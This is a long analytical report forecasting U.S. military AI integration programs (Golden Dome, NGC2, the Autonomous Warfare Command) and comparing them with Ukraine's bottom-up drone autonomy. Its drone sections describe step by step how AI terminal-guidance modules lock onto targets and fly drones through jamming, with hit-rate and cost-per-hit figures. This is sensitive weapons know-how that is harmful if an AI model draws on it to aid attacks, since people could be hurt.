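Kahneman once joined a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member guessed how long the work would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then one of them asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years, and thought this team was slightly below average. They carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

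The first guesses came from an "inside view," in which people look at their own plan, staff and obstacles. The expert's answer was an "outside view," which takes three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects. It has to be broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough that the projects are truly comparable.
2. Find out how those projects ended, including the abandoned ones, and work out how common each result was.
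3. Compare the new project with that spread of results. Start near the average and move away only for good reasons. The standard in the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) is "very robust, reliable and clear evidence."

In the third step, a forecaster can still give some weight to a team's own guess. The middle of the curriculum team's guesses was 24 months, and the middle of the seven-to-ten-year range is 102 months. If the team's guess gets a weight of one-tenth, the forecast is 0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 102, or about 94 months, just under eight years. One-tenth is only an illustration, but the weight should be small when such guesses have usually been wrong.

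Flyvbjerg reports that transport projects exceeded their cost forecasts by an average of 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. Most forecasts were too low, and they did not become more accurate over 70 years. If poor data had caused the errors, planners would have overestimated about as often as they underestimated, and they would have improved with practice. Flyvbjerg concluded that planners were either too optimistic or understating costs to win approval, which is close to Steckler's complaint about the Army.

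### Five out of six

For large integrated military programs, a first list might include Igloo White, Future Combat Systems, the Joint Tactical Radio System, DCGS-A, JADC2 and Maven. The first five fell short in some important way and Maven did not. The simple share is 83 percent, but six cases are too few to trust it. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a more cautious rule. If s of n past cases turned out a certain way, the chance that the next one will is

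(s + 1) / (n + 2).

This amounts to adding one imaginary program that fell short and one that delivered. Here it gives (5 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 75 percent.

That list probably includes too many memorable failures. Adding Link 16, the Navy's radar-sharing system and Blue Force Tracker, which all delivered, gives five failures among nine programs. The estimate drops to 6/11, or 55 percent, only because the list changed. Those three programs aren't a random sample either.

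In a sample this small, a single judgment can noticeably change the estimate. DCGS-A was late but widely used, and counting it as a success would lower the first estimate from 75 to 63 percent. Future Combat Systems depended on the Joint Tactical Radio System, so their problems partly overlapped. Counting the two as one case gives 5/7, or 71 percent. Under Laplace's assumptions, there is a 90 percent chance that the underlying failure rate is between about 48 and 95 percent for the first list, and between about 30 and 78 percent for the longer one.

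The choice of reference class matters even more. Someone forecasting a missile defense network could reasonably look only at air and missile defense. That list might be SAGE, Link 16, the Navy's system, NORAD's cloud software and the Missile Defense Agency's homeland system. The homeland system has been in service since 2004, although its interceptors have missed in many of their tests. If only SAGE counts as a shortfall, the estimate is 2/7, or 29 percent. If the forecast is about lateness, both SAGE and Link 16 count, and the estimate rises to 3/7, or 43 percent.

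The record suggests that very broad programs will probably underdeliver and that narrow ones have closer to even odds, or better, of delivering what they promise. It doesn't support a precise percentage.

### What would break the pattern

Maven benefited from war, from being mostly software, and from having users before it took on larger jobs. Any of these could help another program. Cheaper integration could also help, now that AI can write much of the code.

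| Condition | Golden Dome's command layer | NGC2 | Autonomous Warfare Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Not at home, though regional defenses fought Iran | Partly | Ukraine and Iran supply lessons |
| Software only | No: it must direct radars, satellites and interceptors | No: mostly computers, radios and satellite links | No: it is a headquarters for drones |
| Existing users | Northern Command and missile defense crews | The test divisions | None of its own yet |
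| Cheaper integration | Yes for code, less so for secrecy | Yes, after this year's hackathons | Probably |

Of the four, cheaper integration comes closest to holding everywhere, although it does little about the wait for permissions.

Being software protects military AI programs from cost overruns less than it may seem. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) studied 5,392 IT projects from 2002 to 2014. Most overruns were fairly small, but a few were enormous, far more than a bell curve would predict. The paper used a computer simulation to show that problems spreading between interdependent components could produce this pattern. It also cites Pentagon figures that only 35 percent of the department's IT projects were within budget in fiscal 2020. The projects in the sample cost about $10 million on average, so the study is only a rough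 guide to programs costing billions. But integrated programs have more interdependent parts than most, which makes the extreme overruns more worrying.

### Golden Dome's command layer

Golden Dome is the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Its command-and-control software has to combine a dozen or more separate command systems on one screen where operators could follow a missile from launch to final dive. General Gregory Guillot, head of Northern Command, called this perhaps the biggest challenge, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*.

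The program is a good test of whether divided control causes the trouble. General Michael Guetlein, its director, has authority over the Missile Defense Agency's work on it, and a consortium of companies builds the software under separate contracts. The companies brief Guetlein every week and can vote to expel a member that doesn't do its share. The government is the lead integrator, a job the Army gave to Boeing in Future Combat Systems. In April, Guetlein said that the greatest challenge was organizational rather than technical, according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026).

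However, the government has already scaled back its promise for Golden Dome. Trump expected the whole system to be "fully operational before the end of my term," in January 2029 (PBS, 2026). In September 2026 Guetlein described two stages, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first, due in 2028, would connect existing defenses against attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes on American leaders. The second would add new technology by 2035, about six years after Trump's original deadline.

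The goal for the software's first deadline was also scaled back. In January Guetlein planned to have an integrated command system by the summer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. By March the goal was to demonstrate some part of it. The program held a large test in New Mexico in June, and DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) quotes the program's vice director as saying that the first tests checked software and new links between sensors and weapons. Marcia Holmes, the deputy director, later said the software had "passed with flying colors," but officials have published almost no details.

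At the April hearing, Senator Angus King pointed out that defending Guam would cost about $3.5 billion, so Golden Dome's $175 billion would pay for only 50 defenses of that kind. Guetlein answered that weapons overseas must work alone, while weapons at home can share a network and cover a wider area. This is a fair argument, but it makes Golden Dome depend on the network, a trade similar to the one Future Combat Systems made when it replaced armor with information.

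The Space Development Agency's missile-tracking satellites, which Golden Dome would presumably use, are another risk. GAO found in 2026 that they face integration problems and that their early milestones don't reflect the schedule challenges. The Pentagon may also widen the task again by extending the command system to forces overseas, according to Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control*.

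Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $398 million in the regular budget and $17.1 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass spending alone. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators instead proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Feldscher's *Golden Dome Caucus Will Lose ⅓ of Members Next Month* (2026) describes congressional support as in question.

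Guetlein's price of $185 billion covers something different from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate of $1.2 trillion that people often compare it with. CBO priced a system that would meet Trump's original order and run for 20 years, and space-based interceptors made up about 70 percent of its acquisition cost. Without them, the acquisition cost would be roughly $300 billion, still well above Guetlein's figure. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that CBO's analysts could not check the Pentagon's plan because the program first briefed them five days before a September 29 Senate hearing.

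There is about a 65 percent chance that the Pentagon will declare an initial capability by September 30, 2028. It hasn't published a definition of initial capability, so it can choose one it can meet, and the administration will want a success before the November election. There is perhaps a 20 percent chance that the Pentagon test office's public report on fiscal 2028 will show that ordinary crews directed live intercepts through the new software instead of the older systems. An early sign will be Guam, where the Army is joining parts from 25 programs and prototype efforts across three services and the Missile Defense Agency. If the first working version there, due by the end of September 2027, is late, both forecasts should fall.

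### NGC2

Programs like the Army's new battlefield network have a worse record than programs like Golden Dome's software, because ground units have many more vehicles and radios to connect. Future Combat Systems and the Joint Tactical Radio System both failed to connect them. But this time the Army has tested early versions with soldiers and changed its requirements along the way.

There is about a 35 percent chance that I Corps, the 7th Infantry Division and the 25th Infantry Division will all have the four layers by September 30, 2027, as the Army plans. The Army is already buying much of the hardware, so most of the risk is in the data layer and the applications. The chance that all three will have at least the computing equipment and radios by then is around 75 percent.

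The Army seems to have about a 20 percent chance of meeting its full goal of 11 divisions and four corps by September 30, 2032. To do so, it would have to keep up its pace for six years, through at least one new administration, on a schedule with little slack. The first units will also need newer equipment before the last ones receive theirs. Even if the Army misses that date, it could have a useful network in eight or nine divisions, a much better result than Future Combat Systems.

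### Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for drones and other robotic weapons (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command would have "service-like authorities," powers that normally belong to the services, such as buying equipment. Hegseth said it would join buying with operations and move decisions and money closer to frontline units. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, is setting it up, led by Owen West, who took leave as head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL.

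In a November 30 memo, West and Strasiser promised an initial capability by October 1, 2027. Under the memo, the team was to issue guidance to the forces by December 4, discuss the new powers with Congress by December 31 and nominate a commander by January 7. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth can delegate powers the department already has if Congress doesn't act.

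A new headquarters should be compared with other new commands, because a headquarters differs from a network. Africa Command opened on October 1, 2007, eight months after President George W. Bush announced it, and became independent on schedule a year later. Cyber Command was due to reach its initial capability in October 2009 but did so in May 2010. Since one of the two was late, Laplace's rule gives even odds that the next will be late, though an estimate from two cases deserves little trust.

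The chance that the Pentagon will declare an initial capability by October 1, 2027, is probably higher, at about 70 percent, because the Pentagon decides what counts as one and the memo already includes a way to proceed without Congress. The chance that Congress will have given the command its own buying powers by then is only about 15 percent. Congress usually finishes its annual defense policy bill in December, so the bill for fiscal 2028 would normally arrive more than two months too late. Congress ordered the creation of the closest precedent, Special Operations Command, in 1986, and that command still took years to gain control of its own budget.

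The Pentagon also changed its mind within a few months about who should run drones. In July Hegseth created a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*), and in September he announced the command. Frequent reorganization delayed the Air Force's part of JADC2. An on-time opening ceremony would therefore be weak evidence that the command will get more drones to troops. A better test would be whether, by October 1, 2028, the command has used its own money to contract for drones that units from at least two services are using. There is perhaps a 40 percent chance that it will have done so.

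### A decisive edge?

At Quantico, Hegseth also spoke of achieving "technological and military dominance on the battlefield for decades to come." Integrated AI will soon give one country a decisive edge only if that country fields the system widely, the system works against a capable enemy, rivals can't copy or counter it in time, and the resulting advantage is large enough to settle a war.

The record is most useful on the first of these. Even Maven, the fast case, needed more than nine years to reach 100,000 users, and Link 16 took about 25 years to reach most fighter aircraft. If the United States has trouble connecting its forces, it is unlikely to gain a sudden lead that way. The same is probably true of China, whose experts worry about similar problems.

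Adversaries have also countered earlier programs. The North Vietnamese did so on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, and Soviet missiles made much of SAGE obsolete. The name of Project Agincourt recalls a similar case. Hegseth chose it because English longbows beat a larger French army there in 1415, but as Vincent points out, France went on to win the war.

The best counterexample is the atomic bomb. The United States used it three years after starting the Manhattan Project, and no other country had one for four years after that. But the bomb needed one plane and very little integration, so it is better evidence for sudden advantages from weapons that work alone than from networks that connect everything. An AI system that found flaws in an enemy's software, or designed a much better weapon, could be more like the bomb. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) warns that the outside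 view can miss extreme outcomes with no precedent, and a sudden advantage from such a system would be one.

The record also can't show how good, reliable or safe AI models will become. Most of these programs came before modern AI, and Future Combat Systems failed because of problems like vehicle weight and radios. Model quality alone doesn't determine whether a program delivers, since a program with an excellent model can fall short and a bad model can reach 100,000 people.

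Much better models could, however, do the integration themselves, including the paperwork. At the Army data center in Maryland, waiting for approvals stretched a typical job to weeks this spring. If better models cut that to a day, the older programs would be a poor guide to the next ones.

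## Bottom-up autonomy in Ukraine and the American programs modelled on it

Ukraine is the main example of bottom-up autonomy. Small firms sell a camera and computer chip that fit onto a cheap drone, and soldiers at the front keep using the kits that work. Steckler reports that Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses about 9,000 a day. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot flies into a target while watching video from the drone's camera. Since 2023 the Pentagon has tried several times to get cheap drones to its own troops as quickly as Ukraine does, with very uneven results.

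### What the drones do and what their pilots do

Kateryna Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officers and manufacturers for her March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She found no drone that did the whole job of finding, choosing and attacking a target by itself. Companies were selling modules that each performed one function and were usually smaller than a bar of soap.

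One such function is target recognition. The software scans the video for vehicles, people or guns, labels what it finds and follows it from frame to frame. Its usual range in combat grew from 300 meters to about a kilometer by early 2025. Developers prefer small models trained on few images because they run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain when the Russians change their camouflage. In October 2026 a Ukrainian soldier told Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), of Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, that the software can mark a target a kilometer away that a person may not see. But cheap chips limit accuracy. Steckler found that the best detection models for such devices perform about 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions.

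Drones can also navigate without GPS by comparing what their cameras see with stored satellite images. This works best for drones that fly high, because their view resembles the stored images. An FPV drone flying low over a field has no such reference. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a belt of Russian jammers about 60 kilometers wide along the border, and their routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. The best known, the Lyutyi, has reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. But according to Bondar, a person still did most of the steering on the final approach, following a 15-to-20-page plan that described the mission minute by minute.

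Swarming, in which drones coordinate with each other, is the least mature function. Bondar found only small experiments, and in January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of guidance modules, called the state of swarming "overstated." But Tucker's *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (2026) lists swarming among the methods Ukraine used to retake territory that spring and summer. These accounts could both be right if "swarming" sometimes means many drones attacking together under separate pilots. A true swarm would need radio links between the drones, which the enemy can jam, so it would bring back part of the integration problem.

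The same caution applies to "robot" attacks. In December 2024 Ukrainian troops attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people were steering the machines by remote control.

Software has taken over more of the work since then but hasn't replaced the pilot, the Ukrainian news agency UNN concluded in September in *Without GPS and Constant Communication* (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything on board, although Russia's V2U comes closest.

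### How terminal guidance works

Pilots lose many FPV drones in the last few hundred meters before the target. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with small jammers that block radio signals within 200 to 300 meters. Hills and buildings can also cut the link as the drone descends. Even with a good link, the signal may arrive two or three seconds late. A truck driving at 60 kilometers an hour covers more than 33 meters in two seconds, so the pilot is steering toward where the truck was.

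Terminal guidance hands these last few hundred meters to a computer on the drone. Bondar describes two Ukrainian systems, VGI-9 and The Fourth Law's module, which work in much the same way:

1. On VGI-9, the pilot enters a PIN before the flight, so that Russians who capture the drone can't use its targeting function.
2. The pilot flies toward the target area. The VGI-9 screen shows how strong the signal is compared with the noise, which reveals jamming. If the link gets bad, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area.
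3. The pilot searches the video for a target, using an enlarged image of the center of the view.
4. The pilot locks on, in The Fourth Law's version by flipping a switch. A red square appears around the target, and the computer takes control.
5. One algorithm keeps finding the target in each new image while another flies the drone toward it. A neural network keeps correcting the target's outline as it moves.
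6. If the radio link still works, a VGI-9 pilot can nudge the drone toward a weak spot, such as the thinner armor on a tank. If the link fails, the drone carries on.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a drone test by the company The Fourth Law that its reporter watched in October 2026. The pilot picked a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, saw a red flash and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car by itself. The company says its software controls the last 500 meters, which is far enough out for the drone to lock on before it enters a jammer's 300-meter range.

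The pilot chooses the target, so a drone with only this function doesn't meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system. But if jamming cuts the link after the drone locks on, the pilot can't call off the attack, even if the target turns out to be a decoy.

### How much it helps

The most quoted figure comes from Bondar's March 2025 study. She reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Her interviewees said one or two drones could now do what had taken eight or nine. These claims are roughly consistent, since a unit needs an average of about seven drones per hit at a 15 percent success rate and about 1.3 at 75 percent.

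How much money the module saves depends on the pilot's skill. If a drone costs $500 and the module $300, a hit costs about $3,300 without the module at a 15 percent success rate, and about $1,070 with it at 75 percent. But Bondar also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without help. For a pilot who succeeds 40 percent of the time, a hit without the module costs $1,250, so adding it saves little money, though the pilot still uses fewer drones per hit.

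These success rates come from soldiers and from companies, some of which sell the modules. Several interviewees in different organizations agreed on the rates, which makes them more credible, but the interviewees may have been repeating each other. "Success" here means arriving within what operators call a "reasonable" distance of the target, not destroying it. Russia has also had more than a year and a half to respond since Bondar published. Steckler was still citing her range in August 2026, which suggests that nobody has published a better one.

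Prices are also uncertain. Bondar put The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100 in early 2025, and IEEE Spectrum gave about $50 in a 2026 article quoted on the blog skybrian. The Strategist, an Australian think tank's website, gives $150 for the cheapest version, and Steckler gives $300. These sources are probably describing different versions. Even at $300, the module costs less than many of the drones that carry it.

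Bondar heard that soldiers could learn the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day. Yet Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and kept recruiting. Soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Terminal guidance takes over only the last part of the job, so the pilot still has to reach the area and find a target worth hitting.

### How common the AI drones are

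In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million (Breaking Defense, 2025). It probably fell well short, since the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, found that year that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale (Business Insider, *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*).

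Autonomous drones had become much more visible by 2026. Trench Art's newsletter article *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (July 2026) describes them pounding Russian supply lines, including the Hornet, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. NPR reported in October that dozens of Ukrainian units use The Fourth Law's drone. But the company would tell IEEE Spectrum only that it had sent "more than thousands" of modules to the front, which could be a tiny share of the roughly 3 million drones Ukraine uses in a year.

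Fiber-optic cable is a simpler answer to jamming than AI guidance. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that cable-controlled drones now make up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Unless many of them also have guidance software, no more than 30 percent of the Guard's drones can be AI-guided. The shortage of trained pilots is a better long-term argument for autonomy than jamming, because a cabled drone still needs a trained pilot all the way to the target.

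### Delta, from volunteers' map to national system

Pilots also need to know where to look, and many Ukrainian soldiers find out from Delta, a digital map that works on ordinary phones and tablets. Another study by Bondar, CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, traces Delta to Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group whose engineers began building it in 2016 for troops fighting Russian-backed forces in the Donbas. *The Heart of War*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, dates the early version to 2015. At first the map showed only the enemy's positions and movements.

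The developers added other functions as the war required them. One application streams drone video, and another distinguishes friendly drones from hostile ones. Vezha, which lets several people watch and mark up the same video, came from a battalion of the Territorial Defense Forces. In 2022 the team released more than 30 updates with over 40 new features.

The Ministry of Defense took over Delta in 2023, and in August 2024 the government officially adopted it for the armed forces, National Guard, border guards and police. State ownership made it harder to hire programmers and change the rules. Even so, Bondar found that Delta was improving much faster than when the volunteers ran it alone. Delta is good evidence for starting a system from the bottom up, but it needed a central owner to become a national system.

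Delta serves every branch and level of command, which no JADC2 product yet does, and Bondar thinks it closely resembles what the Pentagon wanted from JADC2. But when she wrote, it mostly collected reports and showed them to people, and the software for managing a whole strike was still in development. That put it closer to Blue Force Tracker with enemy positions added. Delta also benefited from older standards set from above. In 2023 its developers showed that it could exchange data through one of them, Link 16, which lets it work with F-16 fighters.

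Claims about Delta's speed vary widely. Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defense minister, said that getting target data to the people who would strike used to take as much as 72 hours and now takes about two minutes, according to The Lowdown Blog (2025), which reposted the story from Business Insider. In *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a press feature on Delta, a battalion chief of staff said that the unit's time from reporting a target to firing the first artillery rounds fell from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. Myronenko was comparing the worst old cases with a typical new one. The chief of staff's figures are more useful because they describe the same job in the same kind of unit before and after.

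Counts of detected targets can also mislead. In September 2024 the ministry said that Avengers, Delta's video-analysis software, was finding about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. That is more than 600,000 a year, far more than Russia could plausibly have at the front, so the software was almost certainly counting many of them more than once.

### What building from below costs

Ukraine's methods produce many incompatible designs. The military approved 140 types of drone and 33 ground robots in the first nine months of 2024. The company ZIR needs several weeks to a month to fit its target-recognition kit to a new drone. If each of the 140 drones took three weeks, one team would need about eight years to equip them all. Ukraine avoids the worst of this delay because most FPV drones use a few standard frames and manufacturers can work in parallel. But engineers still spend hours making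 new software run on drones that workshops have built by hand or on 3D printers.

The map software is fragmented too. Kropyva, which first became popular with artillery units, is among the three most used combat systems in Ukraine. It shares data with Delta, but nobody has fully integrated the two.

Ukrainian jamming also frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones, Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi said as commander of the country's Unmanned Systems Forces. Delta's developers responded with Mission Control, a shared schedule in which pilots enter the time, place and purpose of each flight. By the time of Bondar's study, pilots were using it to plan about 106,000 missions a month. Units that had avoided a shared system when buying drones therefore came to need one for coordinating flights. The military now increasingly requires manufacturers to connect reconnaissance drones to Delta or similar systems,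 a central standard that came after the product had proved useful.

Quality is also uneven. Before 2022 Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve a new unmanned system, and now it can take as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This is sensible for a cheap drone with a pilot, but soldiers have to discover the faults in combat. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's chief executive, told The Strategist that the industry needs standard benchmarks for AI drones, like those for language models. Without them, a unit can't easily tell a good module from a bad one before using it. Buying is also complicated because Ukraine runs centralized and decentralized purchasing side by side, as CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital* describes.

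### Replicator

In 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks started the Replicator Initiative, promising American forces thousands of cheap autonomous systems, in more than one domain, within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered hundreds of drones.

Most were Switchblades, flying munitions that circle until the operator picks a target. They cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. The comparison is a little unfair because a Switchblade flies farther than most FPV drones. But the Switchblade had already struggled against Russian jamming, which its early tests had not prepared it for.

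Replicator worked more like a traditional program, although Ukraine's drones were an obvious model. A central office set a number and a date, and a committee from the services chose the drones. Two officials who had worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason for the result. Hicks had used the services' existing money to avoid creating "new bureaucracy," but the services then insisted on using their existing contracts. After the committee chose the Switchblade, one office managed the aircraft and another its warhead. The Pentagon has since replaced such offices with managers who each control a whole category of equipment, which should help prevent this kind of divided management.

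Units also received the drones without new instructions on how to fight with them. Delivering a system doesn't ensure that commanders will trust it, either. Steckler gives an example from 2024, when the captain of an American warship fighting the Houthis in Yemen delayed an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat.

### Drone Dominance and LUCAS

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance program began with a competition inspired by Ukraine's drones, with more than $1 billion in contracts at stake. Drones earned points for how well they performed set tasks, how easy they were to use and how fast their makers could produce them. SkyFall, a Ukrainian firm working with Britain's Skycutter, won the first phase with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten ahead of the runner-up. Its drone, the Shrike 10 Fiber, uses a fiber-optic cable, which solves the jamming problem without autonomy.

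The Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS) is the quickest American success so far. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 through a Pentagon program for getting new technology to troops quickly. LUCAS was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later. SpektreWorks had reverse-engineered it from the Iranian Shahed, a cheap one-way attack drone that Russia has used in huge numbers against Ukraine, so the engineers knew the basic design worked before they started.

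LUCAS only partly fits the definition of bottom-up autonomy. A small firm built it quickly and without a shared architecture, but the contract came from the Pentagon, and the drone's main advance was its low price rather than its intelligence.

### Why the outcomes differed

The table leaves out Drone Dominance because its first phase was a contest, not a delivery.

| Program | Scope | Schedule | Cost | Use | Effect in war |
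|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian guidance modules | Narrow and largely met | Spread more slowly than expected in 2025 | $50 to $300 each | Dozens of units for one maker's drone | Many more hits, by users' accounts |
| Delta | Far beyond the original map | No original deadline | No public total | National | Faster strikes, by users' accounts |
| Replicator | Missed: hundreds instead of thousands | Missed | About $100,000 for the main drone | Little guidance for units | No public evidence |
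| LUCAS | One type of drone fielded | In combat within a year | $30 million contract | Flown against Iran | No published hit rate |

Replicator and LUCAS are the most useful pair to compare because the same department bought both within about two years. LUCAS had its own contract, one supplier and a proven design, while Replicator had to use other offices' money and get agreement from several services. The comparison supports the view that divided budgets slow programs down. It doesn't show that a central office would have fixed the problem, because LUCAS succeeded through a small contract rather than central planning.

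Part of the gap also comes from what officials promised, since nobody seems to have promised thousands of LUCAS drones. If each one cost $30,000, the whole contract would buy 1,000, and some of the money presumably went to development. LUCAS was much faster than Replicator but may have delivered no more drones, and Steckler doubts whether such a small firm can scale up.

Lower costs explain why Ukraine can do what neither American program has done. A Ukrainian electronics manufacturer told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns. Ukraine also uses cheap Chinese parts, which the United States restricts in its weapons. One manufacturer said this makes American drones "literally 100 times more expensive" to build. That sounds like an exaggeration, but even a tenfold difference would matter greatly when an army needs thousands of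 drones a day. Replicator's shortage of drones was partly an industrial problem that better management would not have solved.

War matters at least as much because, as with Maven, it lets engineers get honest feedback from users. Skydio, an American company, had built its X2 drone to Pentagon requirements from the early 2010s, when enemies rarely jammed radio signals. The drone used fixed radio frequencies and did badly in Ukraine. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024, then built a model that resists jamming and can navigate without GPS. By early 2025 the company had shipped about 1,000 drones there. Replicator had a deadline but no such users to tell its managers that the Switchblade was a poor choice.

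Some of Ukraine's leaders also judged poorly at first. They resisted FPV drones, and later fiber-optic ones, as too crude, until demands from frontline units and Russia's early lead forced them to change course. An American office in peacetime can stick with a bad choice for much longer, as the Army did with its Shadow drones.

The next American effort is far larger. The Army's SkyFoundry project aims to make and buy millions of drones within two to three years, and the new Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to help get such weapons to troops. Steckler expects most of the cheap drones to still need a pilot and only a much smaller number of large, expensive ones to fly themselves. In that case the Pentagon will need a lot of pilots. The Army's new course on small attack drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year, while Ukraine has more than 30 training centers.

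## Will bottom-up autonomy outpace top-down integration?

Last winter a Ukrainian corps rebuilt a short-range attack drone to fly up to 250 kilometers and used it in combat after about a month of testing. The U.S. Army doesn't expect to finish connecting its divisions until 2032. Whether autonomy will outpace integration depends on what "outpace" means, although comparisons like this make autonomy look certain to win.

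"Outpace" could refer to how much of a force has the new equipment, how much of the kill chain machines handle without a person, or how much of the damage to the enemy comes from the new equipment.

These measures can easily diverge. Suppose that 10 of every 100 drones guide themselves and hit 75 percent of the time, while the other 90 have pilots and hit 25 percent of the time. The self-guiding drones make 7.5 of the 30 hits, so a tenth of the drones produce a quarter of the hits. If a person still chose every target, software took over only the last few seconds of those attacks.

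### The argument for autonomy

The argument that autonomy will spread before integration has three premises. A self-guiding weapon works without many organizations having to agree. Jamming favors weapons that need no radio link. Cheap weapons also improve faster because makers replace them so often.

#### Few agreements

Ukraine's First Corps Azov, which hunts Russian supply trucks, is good evidence that one unit can do a lot on its own. Altman (2026) interviewed one of its officers in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. The corps started with drones such as the American-made Hornet, whose basic version flies 50 kilometers, and changed the engines and communications itself.

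But the officer also described a lot of coordination. Commanders divided the roads among units from across Ukraine, and intelligence staff told the crews which vehicles and cargoes to hit first. Other self-guiding drones also depend on shared data. Ukraine's long-range drones need preloaded satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* describes how the country trains recognition software on its database of battlefield footage.

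Large numbers of drones also have to share airspace and frequencies, and they need a way to tell friends from enemies. Ten drones over one village make 45 pairs that could collide or interfere, and 100 drones make 4,950. The same growth in pairs makes it hard to connect many systems. Steckler found that friendly fire and frequency interference are common on the Ukrainian front, and that American forces still rely on human air traffic controllers to keep aircraft apart.

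The Pentagon ran into this problem with Replicator. In 2024 it hired Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to write software that could coordinate hundreds or thousands of drones (Defense One, 2024). The department struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones, according to Responsible Statecraft's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. In January 2026 it opened another competition, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, for software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet. Officials were still saying in November that capable vehicles alone would not give troops an advantage (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026).

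Defenders of autonomy can answer that simple rules solve much of this. If commanders split 100 drones evenly among ten separate areas, each area has 45 pairs, for a total of 450 instead of 4,950. Azov divides the roads in roughly this way. So autonomy needs few agreements at first and more as the number of drones grows, but they can be much looser than the ones JADC2 needed.

#### Jamming

Guidance software helps drones get through jamming. Kirichenko (2025) puts the accuracy of first-person-view drones at 30 to 50 percent without AI and around 80 percent with it. Russia's experience shows the danger of relying on a communications link. It lost access to the Starlink satellite network early in 2026 and has been looking for a substitute that would make its strikes on Ukrainian supply lines as effective as they were in January, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest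 to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*.

Still, the Azov officer estimated that jamming and other electronic warfare make up only about 10 percent of the effort to stop drones. The Russians also hang nets, fly interceptor drones and post people with shotguns every 50 meters along critical roads. Guidance software doesn't protect a drone from shotguns. The Russians have also painted trucks with zebra stripes, apparently to confuse the recognition software. The 10 percent figure is one officer's estimate, though, and the share may be low partly because Ukrainian drones already resist jamming, which would push the Russians toward other defenses.

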